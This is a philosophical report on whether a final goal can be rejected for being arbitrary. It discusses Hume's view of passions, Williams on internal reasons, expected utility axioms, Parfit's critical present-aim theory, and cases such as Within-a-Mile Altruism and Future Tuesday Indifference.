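# Whether a goal can be rejected for being arbitrary, if all goals are

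## The question and its terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Most people have several, such as the happiness of their children or freedom from pain. When a final goal strikes people as bizarre, they often call it arbitrary and consider that enough to reject it. But a critic asked why his own final goals matter will run out of answers fairly soon, because they serve no further goal either. It is then hard to see why the charge should count against the eccentric and not against him. David Hume and Immanuel Kant already disagreed in the eighteenth century about whether reason can find fault with final goals at all.

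A short exchange on an online forum about rationality illustrates the disagreement. The participants were arguing about whether rationality can guide people in choosing goals, or only in reaching the goals they have. One thought that a society trying to defeat death and travel to the stars had better goals than a society of status-seekers. Others replied that this judgment only expressed the goals he already had, and that someone else could just as well favor the society with the richest social hierarchy.

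A writer then offered the test case of a man who values only the lives of people born within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and values them for their own sake. The writer had first used an example in which the agent's preferences reverse over time, but he conceded that the reversal might be what strikes people as irrational. The man in the Pisa case could pursue his goal consistently all his life. The writer argued that the man is still open to rational criticism, just as a scientific theory would be if it depended on such a specific and arbitrary line.

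The opponent would not call the other person's goal irrational. He would oppose it because it conflicts with his own goals. Its arbitrariness would not be his reason, since he does not mind arbitrariness in goals that suit him.

The two are closer in practice than they sound. Presumably both would vote against the man from Pisa if he proposed to close every hospital outside his circle. They agree that he is a danger to everyone born elsewhere, but disagree about whether he is also making a mistake.

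### Goals, reasons and criticism

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means. The example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is another word for final) is giving a sister penicillin to save her life. The essay separates the two kinds of value as strictly as a programming language separates types of data, with outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) on one list and actions (give the drug, withhold it) on another. Final goals concern outcomes. An action gets its value from the outcomes it makes likely, and the standard formula is expected utility:

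$$V(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is how much the agent values outcome $o$ for its own sake, and $P(o\mid a)$ is how likely $o$ is if he takes action $a$. Suppose the sister's living counts as 1 and her dying as 0, and her chance of living is 0.8 with penicillin and 0.4 without. Giving the drug is then worth 0.8 and withholding it 0.4. If she turns out to have a virus, which penicillin does not treat, the two actions are worth the same. The agent then drops the instrumental goal but still values his sister's life as much as before.

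So an easy way to criticise an instrumental goal is to correct the belief behind it. This doesn't work in the Pisa case. If the man thought that people born elsewhere felt nothing, someone could show him that they do, but he doesn't think that. His peculiarity is in $U$, which the formula takes as given.

Other outcomes can outweigh a final goal without turning it into an instrumental one. The same essay raises the worry that a sister's survival might be a mere means, since nobody would save her if a black hole were going to swallow the Earth as a result. Her survival is still a final goal in that case, but the loss of the Earth outweighs it.

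A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, rather than one that merely explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company, which would explain her action without counting in favour of it. The distinction matters for goals because people often answer "Why do you want that?" with autobiography. "My father took me to the matches" explains a man's love of a football club, and it may or may not also be a reason to love it.

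Normative reasons also have weight, and one can outweigh another. There is a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. Similarly, the fact that somebody else's goal conflicts with one's own could be a reason to act against it without being a sufficient reason.

This report uses *irrational* in the English philosopher Derek Parfit's wide sense, to mean open to rational criticism. A plan can be disliked or harmful without being irrational, as when a burglar does a great deal of harm with a plan that contains no error in reasoning. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) give the example of a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work. Most people would readily call this irrational, since the person fails to do what they themselves think they should. Wallace and Kiesewetter also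 count it as irrational to fear something one knows to be harmless, so feelings can be irrational as well as beliefs and plans. Philosophers still dispute whether a final goal can be irrational when the agent is consistent and has the facts right. Humeans hold that it cannot, because we can use reason to assess only beliefs, means and consistency.

To *oppose* a goal is to act so that another agent achieves it less fully. This doesn't imply any judgment of the other agent's reasoning. Rival bidders at an auction, for example, oppose each other's goals, but neither has to think the other has reasoned badly. So the man who would fight the Pisa goal without calling it irrational is not contradicting himself.

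### Four senses of "arbitrary"

People use "arbitrary" for at least four different complaints about a goal.

A goal is *ungrounded* when nobody can give a further reason for it. For example, a woman wants to hear rain on the roof at night because she likes the sound, but she can't say why that matters. A final goal serves no further goal, but it isn't necessarily ungrounded, because a reason for wanting something need not be another thing one wants. Some philosophers think that the way agony feels is a reason to want it to stop. If they are right, the wish to avoid agony is both final and grounded.

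A goal is *accidental* when what caused someone to have it could easily have been different. For example, a man supports the football club of the town where he grew up. If his mother had taken the job she nearly took in the next town, he would support the rival club there just as passionately.

A goal is *uneven* when it treats two cases differently even though there is no relevant difference between them. For example, a teacher's goal is uneven if he wants his pupils to do well but cares less about those whose surnames come late in the alphabet.

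A goal is *not universally persuasive* when no argument would lead every rational agent to adopt it. For example, a sensible, well-informed person can listen to a friend talk for an hour about climbing mountains and still prefer to stay at home.

A goal can be arbitrary in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a doctor wants to relieve pain wherever it occurs, and has this goal only because a childhood illness put her in hospital. Her goal is accidental but not uneven, since she draws no line between one patient's pain and another's. If the teacher's bias were so strongly determined by his genes that no ordinary change in his upbringing would have removed it, it would hardly be accidental, but it would be just as uneven. The climber's goal is not universally persuasive, but she can say a lot about what makes climbing worthwhile, so it is not obviously ungrounded.

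How much a goal's persuasiveness can differ from its grounding depends on what "rational agent" means. If it means an agent who responds to every reason there is, then an agent who is unmoved by a good reason is not fully rational, and his indifference shows little about the goal. If it means only an agent who is informed and consistent, there may be good reasons that don't move some rational agents.

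The goal of the man from Pisa looks uneven, which is the complaint the writer who devised the case had in mind. It is probably ungrounded too, and no argument seems likely to recommend it to everyone. Nobody can tell whether it is accidental, because the story doesn't include how he came by it.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes from three claims, each of which has some appeal.

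1. Arbitrariness is enough to reject a goal.
2. Every final goal is arbitrary.
3. There are final goals, one's own among them, that one need not reject.

In these claims, rejecting a goal means holding that its owner is open to rational criticism for having it, which goes further than declining to share it. People who do not want to collect stamps do not usually think that stamp collectors have made an error.

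Claims 1 and 2 together entail that one should reject every final goal, which contradicts claim 3. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one removes the contradiction. The main views can be sorted by which claim they give up, but two of them need defining first.

Realism about reasons is the view that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. In Wallace and Kiesewetter's terms, there are facts about what people have reason to do that are prior to anyone's deliberation, and deliberation is answerable to them. So on this view, someone can miss a reason even after working out everything their desires imply.

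Constructivists agree that there are truths about reasons, but hold that those truths are determined by what follows from the standpoint of agents who value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) contrasts this view with realism by saying that normative truths, if there are any, are not made true by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which the truth of a normative claim consists in its following from the practical point of view, which is that of someone who already values things.

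The views then line up as follows.

- The Humean view denies claim 1, since it holds that no final goal is irrational in itself, arbitrary or not.
- Street denies claim 1 too: a goal that rests on nothing further can still give its holder reasons.
- Realists about reasons deny claim 2, because they think some goals are worth having whatever anyone wants.
- Those who think that arbitrary lines make a goal irrational also deny claim 2, since plenty of final goals draw no such line.
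- Kantian constructivists deny claim 2 on the ground that anyone who values anything must value rational agency, in others as well as in himself.
- Those who judge arbitrariness by their own standards deny claim 2 because, by those standards, some goals pass.
- Levelling arguments keep claims 1 and 2 and deny claim 3. They run from the arbitrariness of all goals to the conclusion that nobody may prefer, impose or oppose any.

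All this assumes that "arbitrary" means the same thing in claims 1 and 2, and in ordinary argument it often doesn't. Claim 1 is most plausible when the word means uneven. If the teacher can point to nothing about the late-alphabet pupils that would justify caring less about them, he does seem to have gone wrong. Claim 2 is most plausible when the word means ungrounded, because reasons do seem to run out eventually. On these readings, the two claims don't contradict each other. One can reject uneven goals, admit that every final goal is ungrounded, and keep one's own goals so long as they are even.

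The puzzle is harder to state convincingly if "arbitrary" keeps a single sense throughout. If it means ungrounded, claim 1 requires a further reason for every goal, another for that reason, and so on without end. Someone might fairly conclude that the fault lies in this requirement rather than in the goals. If it means accidental, claim 2 is partly about what causes goals, and the answer probably varies. A man could easily have supported a different football club, but he could not easily have lacked his aversion to being burned. If it means not universally persuasive, claim 1 allows a goal to be rejected merely because the most stubborn agent who still counts as rational is not persuaded. If it means uneven, claim 2 looks false, since the doctor who wants to relieve pain wherever it occurs seems to be a counterexample.

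That last answer is less secure than it looks, because a goal is uneven only if it depends on an irrelevant difference, and somebody has to decide which differences are relevant. Most people will say that a birthplace near the Leaning Tower is irrelevant to the value of a life and that the capacity to feel pain is relevant. The man from Pisa will disagree about the birthplace. If the critic has no reason for his list of relevant differences, then his charge of unevenness rests on an ungrounded list, and his position is closer to that of his opponent on the forum than he supposed.

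## The Humean view that final goals cannot be irrational

A Humean would not be troubled to learn that the critic's list of relevant differences has no further support. He thinks that every chain of reasons for wanting things ends in something the agent simply wants, and that the agent makes no error in wanting it, whether he wants everyone's pain to stop or only the pain of people born near the Leaning Tower. The view is named after Hume, although most people who hold it today disagree with him about the rationality of means.

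### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume tries to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The other concerns causes and effects. Someone who expects pain from a thing feels an aversion to it, and causal reasoning extends the aversion to whatever would bring that thing about. But if he cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they were connected would not move him. In both cases, reasoning only directs an impulse that came from somewhere else. Hume adds that only a contrary impulse can hold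 an impulse back. Reason cannot produce one, so it cannot oppose a passion, and he concludes that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions.

All this is about what moves people. It doesn't yet show that a passion can't be mistaken, and for that Hume has a separate argument:

1. A passion does not represent anything. An angry man is in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall, and the state is not a copy of anything else.
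2. A thing can contradict truth or reason only if it is a copy that disagrees with what it represents.
3. So a passion cannot contradict truth or reason.

Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. A man may hope for or fear something that doesn't exist, or he may choose means that won't get him what he wants because he is wrong about causes and effects. He thinks the fault in both cases lies in the judgment, and that the passion ends once the judgment changes. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

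Hume argues that a preference can be contrary to reason only if it involves a false judgment. So it is not contrary to reason, he writes, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. The argument therefore applies to extreme altruism as well as extreme selfishness.

Premise 1 is hard to accept as Hume states it. Unlike being five feet tall, anger is directed at someone and is about something, and a desire for rain is about rain. Modern Humeans usually reply that desires do have objects, but that a desire is not mistaken when it fails to match the world, as a belief is. If it is not raining, a man who believes that it is raining is wrong, while a man who wants rain only has an unsatisfied desire. This reply seems to give Hume most of what he needs.

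Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because it makes truth reason's only standard. In Wallace and Kiesewetter's example, someone fears a thing they know to be harmless. This person has no false belief, so Hume has to say that the fear is not contrary to reason, and many people would disagree. Hume could answer that they are mistaking a passion for reason. He holds that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people take them for conclusions of reason. Someone who feels that reason condemns the man from Pisa may just be feeling calm benevolence. If Hume is right, that explains the feeling, but a realist about reasons can explain it too.

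Hume's two exceptions also don't cover a man who wants his toothache cured and knows that the dentist would cure it, but stays at home out of inertia. He has no false belief about means, so on Hume's account he does nothing contrary to reason, though most present-day Humeans would call him irrational. Partly because of such differences, Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, calls the modern theory "neo-Humean" and remarks that Hume does not seem to have been a Humean.

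### Williams on internal reasons

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern version in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), where he asks what it means to say that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim implies that the person has some motive the action would serve, while on the external reading it could be true whatever the person's motives were.

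On the simplest internal theory, a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires. Williams thinks this is too simple. He gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. It would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, so Williams says that he only thinks he has one. If he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. What someone has reason to do can therefore differ from what he now wants to do, even though it still depends on his motives.

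Williams calls all of those motives together the agent's subjective motivational set. It includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things, none of which need be selfish. He later summed up the view by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from this set to doing it. Deliberation involves much more than finding means to an end. People work out how to fit two aims into one day, or decide what would make an evening entertaining. They can also lose a desire by vividly imagining what it would be like to satisfy it.

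His example of an external claim comes from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family would maintain their claim even if they learned that none of his motives led towards enlisting, so they cannot mean that he has an internal reason.

Williams argues that such claims are false or confused. If something is a reason, it must be possible for someone to act on it, so it must be able to help explain an action. A fact that holds whatever Owen wants explains nothing he does. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, the belief might move him, but by then he would care about family honour and so have an internal reason. Stirring speeches from his relatives might bring him to believe it, but the defender of external reasons needs him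 to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. If he could do that from his existing motives, he already had an internal reason. If he couldn't, Williams sees no other rational process that would lead him to the belief.

The weak point is the notion of sound deliberation. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied that the link between reasons and motives can't settle which ways of thinking are sound, a point Sobel (2011) endorses in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. Suppose that sound deliberation included giving weight to other people's pain. Then anyone who deliberated soundly would be moved by it, which would satisfy Williams's requirement that reasons be able to motivate. It takes a further argument to show that deliberation can draw only on what the agent already cares about.

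Williams thinks the family can still sensibly call someone inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be nicer if he were different. He objects to the added suggestion that such a person is irrational, which he calls "bluff" once the speaker has given up any claim about the person's own motives. He also admits that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. Imagination might lead the man from Pisa from something he already cares about to caring about people born elsewhere. Williams's view implies only that if no such route exists, the man has no reason to change.

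### What the axioms of utility theory leave open

The formula for expected utility assumes that the agent has a utility function $U$. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when an agent has such a function at all. They considered preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances of various outcomes, and used conditions that textbooks now usually state as four axioms:

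- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as getting B for certain.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some chance, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same chance, and otherwise C.

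If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $U$ such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The values of $U$ are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The axioms mention outcomes only as A, B and C. So if someone's preferences satisfy them, they will still do so after any relabelling of the outcomes. Let $\pi$ be a rule that swaps outcomes around. The new agent's utility function is then

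$$U'(o)=U(\pi(o))$$

and she maximises its expected value just as consistently as the old agent did. Take a fairly ordinary person for whom nothing happening is worth 1, a scratched finger 0.99 and the destruction of the world 0. Swapping the last two produces someone for whom the destruction of the world is worth 0.99 and a scratched finger 0. She would choose the certain destruction of the world over a 2 per cent chance of a scratch, because the gamble is worth only 0.98 to her. No axiom is violated. Anyone who wants to call her irrational has to appeal to something besides the axioms.

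It can even be hard to tell whether someone has violated them. The usual complaint against a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is that she will pay a dollar for each exchange and end up with what she started with, three dollars poorer. Hubin compares her with a man called Arnold at a spa where it costs a dollar to enter any room. Arnold pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the jacuzzi again. Nobody thinks he was foolish, since he wanted some time in each, but his behaviour has the same pattern as hers. Hubin concludes that behaviour alone can't show that someone is inconsistent, because we also need to know what the person cares about. A Humean can accept this, since what Arnold cares about is a fact about him, and someone could ask him.

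### What a Humean can still criticise

Hubin's main example is Amelia, who has an overbearing mother and wants a healthy relationship with her for its own sake. Her case, together with the points above, shows how much criticism the view allows:

- A goal may depend on a false belief, like the desire to drink the liquid in Williams's bottle.
- Conduct may work against a goal. Amelia keeps saying things that start quarrels, although she doesn't want to quarrel.
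- A means may be the wrong one. Amelia tries to keep the peace because she thinks that this will eventually make her mother less overbearing, when in fact only standing up to her would do so.
- Preferences may be inconsistent, once it is clear what the agent cares about.
- An agent may want something only because he has never properly imagined it.
- It may be a bad idea to *have* a certain final goal. If a healthy relationship is out of reach and Amelia can't stop wasting effort on it, she would achieve more of her other goals by ceasing to want it.

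These faults don't all reflect on the agent in the same way. Hubin says that if Amelia had no evidence that keeping the peace would fail, her choice was inadvisable, but she was not irrational to make it. The advice to stop wanting a healthy relationship is based on the harm to her other goals, and doesn't imply that a healthy relationship is a bad thing to want.

The man from Pisa could escape everything on this list, as long as his goal doesn't interfere with his other goals. A Humean can call him callous, but can't call his final goal irrational in itself.

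### Opposition without a charge of irrationality

On the forum, the opponent said he would oppose the other man's goal because it conflicted with his own. He can use the Humean view to explain this in more detail.

1. A has the final goal E.
2. B's pursuit of another goal, F, makes E less fully achieved.
3. A can hinder B, and E would then be more fully achieved.
4. An agent has a reason to do what would further his final goals.
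5. So A has a reason to hinder B.

B figures in the argument only as a cause. The argument would work just as well if B were a river about to flood, and nobody would think the river had reasoned badly. No premise concerns B's rationality or whether F is arbitrary.

The same holds when the reasoning is put in terms of expected utility. If failing to achieve E counts as 0, then the net value to A of hindering B is

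$$\big[P(E\mid \text{hinder})-P(E\mid \text{not})\big]\,U_A(E)-c$$

where $c$ is whatever else A loses by doing so. Suppose that E is keeping a hospital open, that A values it at 10, and that a campaign costing 1 would raise the chance of saving the hospital from 0.5 to 0.9. The campaign is then worth 3 to A on balance. B's own utility function does not appear. It would matter only if A cared about B's getting what he wants, in which case frustrating him would be part of the cost $c$.

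The reason to hinder B may not be sufficient, since other goals can add to $c$. The man from Pisa also has a reason of exactly the same kind to hinder A if keeping the hospital open takes money from the hospital inside the five-mile circle. Hubin accepts such consequences. He says he would urge people with the fundamental values of the National Socialist Party to act *against* the reasons they have in his sense, so he would be opposing them without telling them that they had miscalculated.

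Many people will find it hardest to accept the view's implication that a committed Nazi has reasons to do what he does, even if they agree that he is not irrational. *Subjective Prohibitions*, a 2010 blog post, suggests that opponents should attack the Humean at this point, and uses the example of a man wondering whether to torture a puppy. If he wants to strongly enough and none of his other desires count against it, desire-based theories seem to imply that he ought to. Someone could reject that implication without holding that everybody has reasons to be kind. A Humean of Hubin's sort will reply that "he has a reason" means only that the act would serve what the man values, not that anyone else recommends it. This reply makes the implication less shocking by weakening the meaning of "reason".

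### Parfit's agony argument

Parfit's own objection is more ambitious. He claims that all desire-based theories of reasons are false because they can't explain why everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. Sobel, who discusses a 2009 draft of Parfit's book *On What Matters*, sets the argument out like this:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Desire-based theories can't account for that reason.
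3. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit imagines a man who knows that an event will cause him agony later and who, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire now to avoid that agony. A theory that counts only his present desires implies that he has no reason to try to avoid it. One might object that a sensation isn't agony unless the person badly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees that the man will want the agony to stop when it comes, but points out that he may still have no such desire today.

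Using agony as the example makes the argument harder to resist than the older complaint that people have reasons to be moral whether or not they care about morality. As Sobel notes, many defenders of desire-based theories accept that a person's reasons to be moral depend on what he happens to want. Few want to say the same about his reasons to avoid agony. Sobel therefore accepts premise 1 and attacks premise 2.

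His main proposal, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, is that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to make it easier to get. The man will want to escape his agony when it comes, so he will then have a reason to escape it, and therefore he has a reason now to prevent it. Under this principle, the agent should care now about whatever he will care about later. The principle does not rank goals by their worth, and it gives him no guidance until he starts to care about something "for no good reason".

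Parfit thinks his opponents can't use this principle, since they may require only good procedure and not particular concerns. Sobel answers that transitivity also restricts which preferences a person may end up with, yet everyone treats it as a rule of procedure. He adds that if the principle turned out to be incompatible with "subjectivism", as philosophers call the desire-based view, he would rather give up the name than the principle, since all reasons would still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

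The American philosopher Thomas Nagel had asked whether any rationale for requiring a man to take account of his own future desires would also require him to take account of other people's present ones. Sobel replies that a person lasts through time, so his future concerns are his own, while his neighbour's are not. This fits the ordinary idea of a person well enough. But Sobel admits that he has said little to show that the principle is true, and that it faces difficulties when present and future values clash. For example, someone who expects to become vicious may reasonably refuse to prepare for his future desire to torture people.

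Accepting the transfer principle means that Sobel has to abandon Williams's theory in its original form, because a person can deliberate from everything he now cares about and still be unmoved by his future agony. Sobel suspects that Williams's theory was Parfit's real target, which would explain why Parfit counts only present desires. The agony argument does seem to be a serious objection to Williams's version, but Sobel's version can escape it if the transfer principle is acceptable. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, also rejects Parfit's criticisms of subjectivism.

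One part of Parfit's position helps his opponents. He says that desire-based theories are "built on sand", because their chains of reasons begin with desires that nobody has a reason to have. But he also holds that agony is bad because people intensely dislike the sensation, and that they have no reason to dislike it. So on his own account, an attitude that someone has no reason to have can still give them a reason. Sobel concludes that Parfit cannot consistently claim that an attitude provides reasons only if there is a reason for having it. Sobel's earlier paper *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) argued that nobody yet had a plausible way to explain reasons of mere taste without appealing to desires.

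If Parfit is nevertheless right, at least one pattern of final concern, indifference to one's own future agony, is open to rational criticism, and the Humean view is false as a general claim. This would not show that the man from Pisa is mistaken, because he may be as careful about his own future as anyone. A critic would also have to show that other people's agony gives him reasons.

### Whether instrumental reason can stand alone

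In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, which first appeared in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that nobody can be required to take the means to his ends unless there are also ends that he is required to have. Humeans usually take the requirement about means for granted. If Korsgaard is right, they can't keep it and drop all requirements about ends.

Part of her argument is a dilemma, which Hubin discusses at length. If a person's ends are whatever he actually pursues, he can't fail to pursue them, and a rule that nobody could break would not guide anybody. Hubin compares such a rule to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who is proud that even the sun obeys him but orders it to set only when it was going to set anyway. If a person's ends are instead what he "really" wants, which may differ from what he is about to do, the Humean must say that he *ought* to pursue what he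 really wants. That claim goes beyond advice about means, because it gives the end itself some authority.

Hubin thinks that the Humean can easily avoid the king's problem. Amelia's quarrelsome remarks are not what she wants, and neither is peace with her mother except as a means, so there is plenty of room between her ends and what she does. He takes the question of authority more seriously, and restates it as three claims that together lead to disaster:

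- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ends are beyond rational evaluation in themselves.

If all three were true, practical reason would endorse nothing. Korsgaard would give up the last claim, and Hubin gives up the middle one.

He defends this with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A statute is valid because some more basic law authorises it, but this chain of authorisation must end somewhere. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen asked what makes the most basic law valid, and answered that its validity is presupposed. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the question was confused, because to call a law valid is to say that it passes the tests set by the legal system's basic rule. Hart held that the basic rule itself is neither valid nor invalid, and that it is in force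 because people accept it. He compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, because it makes no sense to ask whether that bar is correct.

Hubin says the same about final goals. On his view, for an action to be rationally advisable for someone just *is* for it to stand in the right relation to her final goals. Those goals are facts about her psychology and are neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. So a goal can be ungrounded and still make some actions advisable and others inadvisable, which is what he means by the "groundless normativity" of instrumental reason. If he is right, the lack of a further reason for a goal does not disqualify it, so a critic cannot reject the Pisa goal on that ground alone.

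An example from the American philosopher Warren Quinn makes this harder to believe. He imagined having an odd disposition to turn on any radio he saw was off, and he couldn't see how this would give him even the slightest reason to do so. Hubin agrees that it wouldn't, because being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, he says, without valuing that. But he suspects that Quinn would still have seen no reason to turn on the radios even if the disposition had come with pleasure at every working radio and regret at every one missed. Quinn and Korsgaard think that some further principle must give a person's attitudes their authority, whereas Hubin thinks that none is needed.

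Hubin openly accepts a limit to his answer. Calling an action advisable for someone evaluates it from within her own values, which does not settle what she should do, full stop. He has no argument that would persuade someone who sees no interest in that kind of evaluation. Korsgaard wanted to know why anyone *must* take the means to his ends, and it is doubtful that Hubin has given her the kind of "must" she was after, though there may not be one.

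Other replies concede more to the Humean, or require less. Sobel argues that a reason to achieve something already includes a reason to take the means, so no second principle needs justifying. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) holds that the instrumental principle can bind a person who does not endorse the end he has chosen. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is any such norm. He argues that a norm must be something that one can reasonably expect people to follow but that they could also violate, and he finds no interpretation of the instrumental norm that meets both conditions.

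If Finlay is right, a Humean can no longer use premise 4 of the argument about A and B to say that A is rationally required to hinder B. But A still wants E and believes that hindering B would help to achieve it. Hume would have expected A to act on that desire and belief even if no norm required it.

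## The view that arbitrary lines make a goal irrational

Hume's argument depends on the premise that reason deals only with truth and falsity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects that premise. He argues that people have reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be irrational even if it doesn't rest on a false belief. It may simply give its owner no good reason to act. His clearest examples are uneven patterns of concern, much like that of the man from Pisa.

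### Three versions of the present-aim theory

Parfit bases his argument on what he calls the present-aim theory, according to which a person's reasons depend on what they want or value when they act. He distinguishes three versions of the theory.

On the instrumental version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires. Only desires for final goals count. Stronger desires have more weight, but several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. This version gives no grounds for criticising the desires themselves.

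On the deliberative version, the desires that count are those the person would have after "ideal deliberation", when he knows the relevant facts, thinks clearly and is free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if learning it would change his desires. Williams's theory is roughly of this kind.

The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. On this version, a person who knows the facts and thinks clearly has most reason to do what would best fulfil his desires that are not irrational. Parfit leaves open whether concern for other people's needs is rationally required. He thinks philosophers have neglected this version because they treat two claims as one, that reasons depend on desires and that no desire can be irrational. Someone can deny the second claim and still accept most of the first.

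Parfit tests the deliberative version with Hume's example of someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Suppose that this person owns a Doomsday Machine, knows all the facts and is thinking clearly. On the deliberative version, it would be rational for him to use the machine. A defender might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference, and Parfit considers two interpretations of this reply.

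The reply may be true by definition, because "thinking clearly" excludes preferences of that sort. But then the defender must decide which preferences to exclude, and so admits that some are irrational in themselves. Or the reply may be a prediction about what people would want, which is hard to verify. Even if the prediction is true, Parfit says, a complete theory of rationality should count the preference as irrational, rather than rely on nobody having it.

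This seems right, but it will persuade only people who already think the preference is irrational. A Humean who accepts that the owner of the machine makes no mistake has nothing to explain. The critical version therefore needs examples where the mistake is hard to deny.

### Odd desires and uneven ones

Parfit is surprisingly lenient about odd desires. He thinks a reason for wanting something is usually a feature of the thing, as when a book is worth reading because it is witty. In his view, it is therefore irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, but he doubts that many actual desires are like this. Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He even defends couples who, according to one story, leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy so that their lives will end at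 the best point.

He holds that the likes and dislikes involved in physical sensations are never irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many people can't bear the squeak of chalk, though they don't mind other squeaks that sound very similar.

Preferences about *which* pains and pleasures to have are different. If someone must suffer one of two pains and picks the one he will find worse, his choice needs an explanation, such as penance or a wish to toughen himself. Parfit removes every such explanation in the case he calls Future Tuesday Indifference.

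Parfit describes a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone would, but he never cares beforehand about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit concludes that this pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Street disagrees because she thinks a person's reasons must come from his own values.

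Parfit answers the complaint that the case is too bizarre to judge by comparing it with ordinary attitudes. Most people care more about the near future than the distant future. He imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain starting in thirteen months over two weeks starting in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit allows that it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off. But he finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter only half as much because it will come in 53 weeks rather than 52.

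The example closest to the Pisa case is Within-a-Mile Altruism. A man cares greatly about everyone less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further away. If a flood strikes people within a mile, he gives generously, but he gives nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares less about their suffering, not because he has a policy to limit his spending. Parfit accepts that people may care more about their own community, but he calls this man's pattern of concern irrational.

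Parfit also says that someone with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. Oddly, this means that if a completely selfish man came to care about people within a mile of his house, he would become kinder but also, on Parfit's view, more open to rational criticism. Parfit could reply that he is criticising the man's pattern of concern, not saying that the man was better before. But the example does show how little the charge of irrationality can have to do with whether a person's goals do any good.

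It is also unclear whether Parfit objects to the sharpness of the line or to the feature the man uses to draw it. If the man's concern faded gradually with distance, there would be no line, but a critic could still ask why distance matters. Some sharp lines also seem acceptable. For example, a mother may care far more about her own children than about the children next door. So the objection has to be to the feature. Parfit says that being over a mile away is a "purely positional" property and not an intrinsic difference in the people concerned. But being someone's child isn't an intrinsic difference either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

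### Principles against arbitrary differences

In her book *Time Biases* (2018), the American philosopher Meghan Sullivan turns the complaint into the general principle that a prudentially rational agent's preferences "are insensitive to arbitrary differences" (quoted in Campbell's 2019 review of the book). Prudence here means concern for one's own good, and a difference is arbitrary if it gives no prudential reason to prefer one thing to another. Sullivan uses the principle to explain, for example, why it is irrational to value an object more just because one has owned it for a while. Sullivan (2014) had similarly written in *Featured Philosop-her* that the typical argument against caring more about the near future is that such preferences are not based on distinctions that rational agents ought to attend to, and that they reduce a person's overall well-being.

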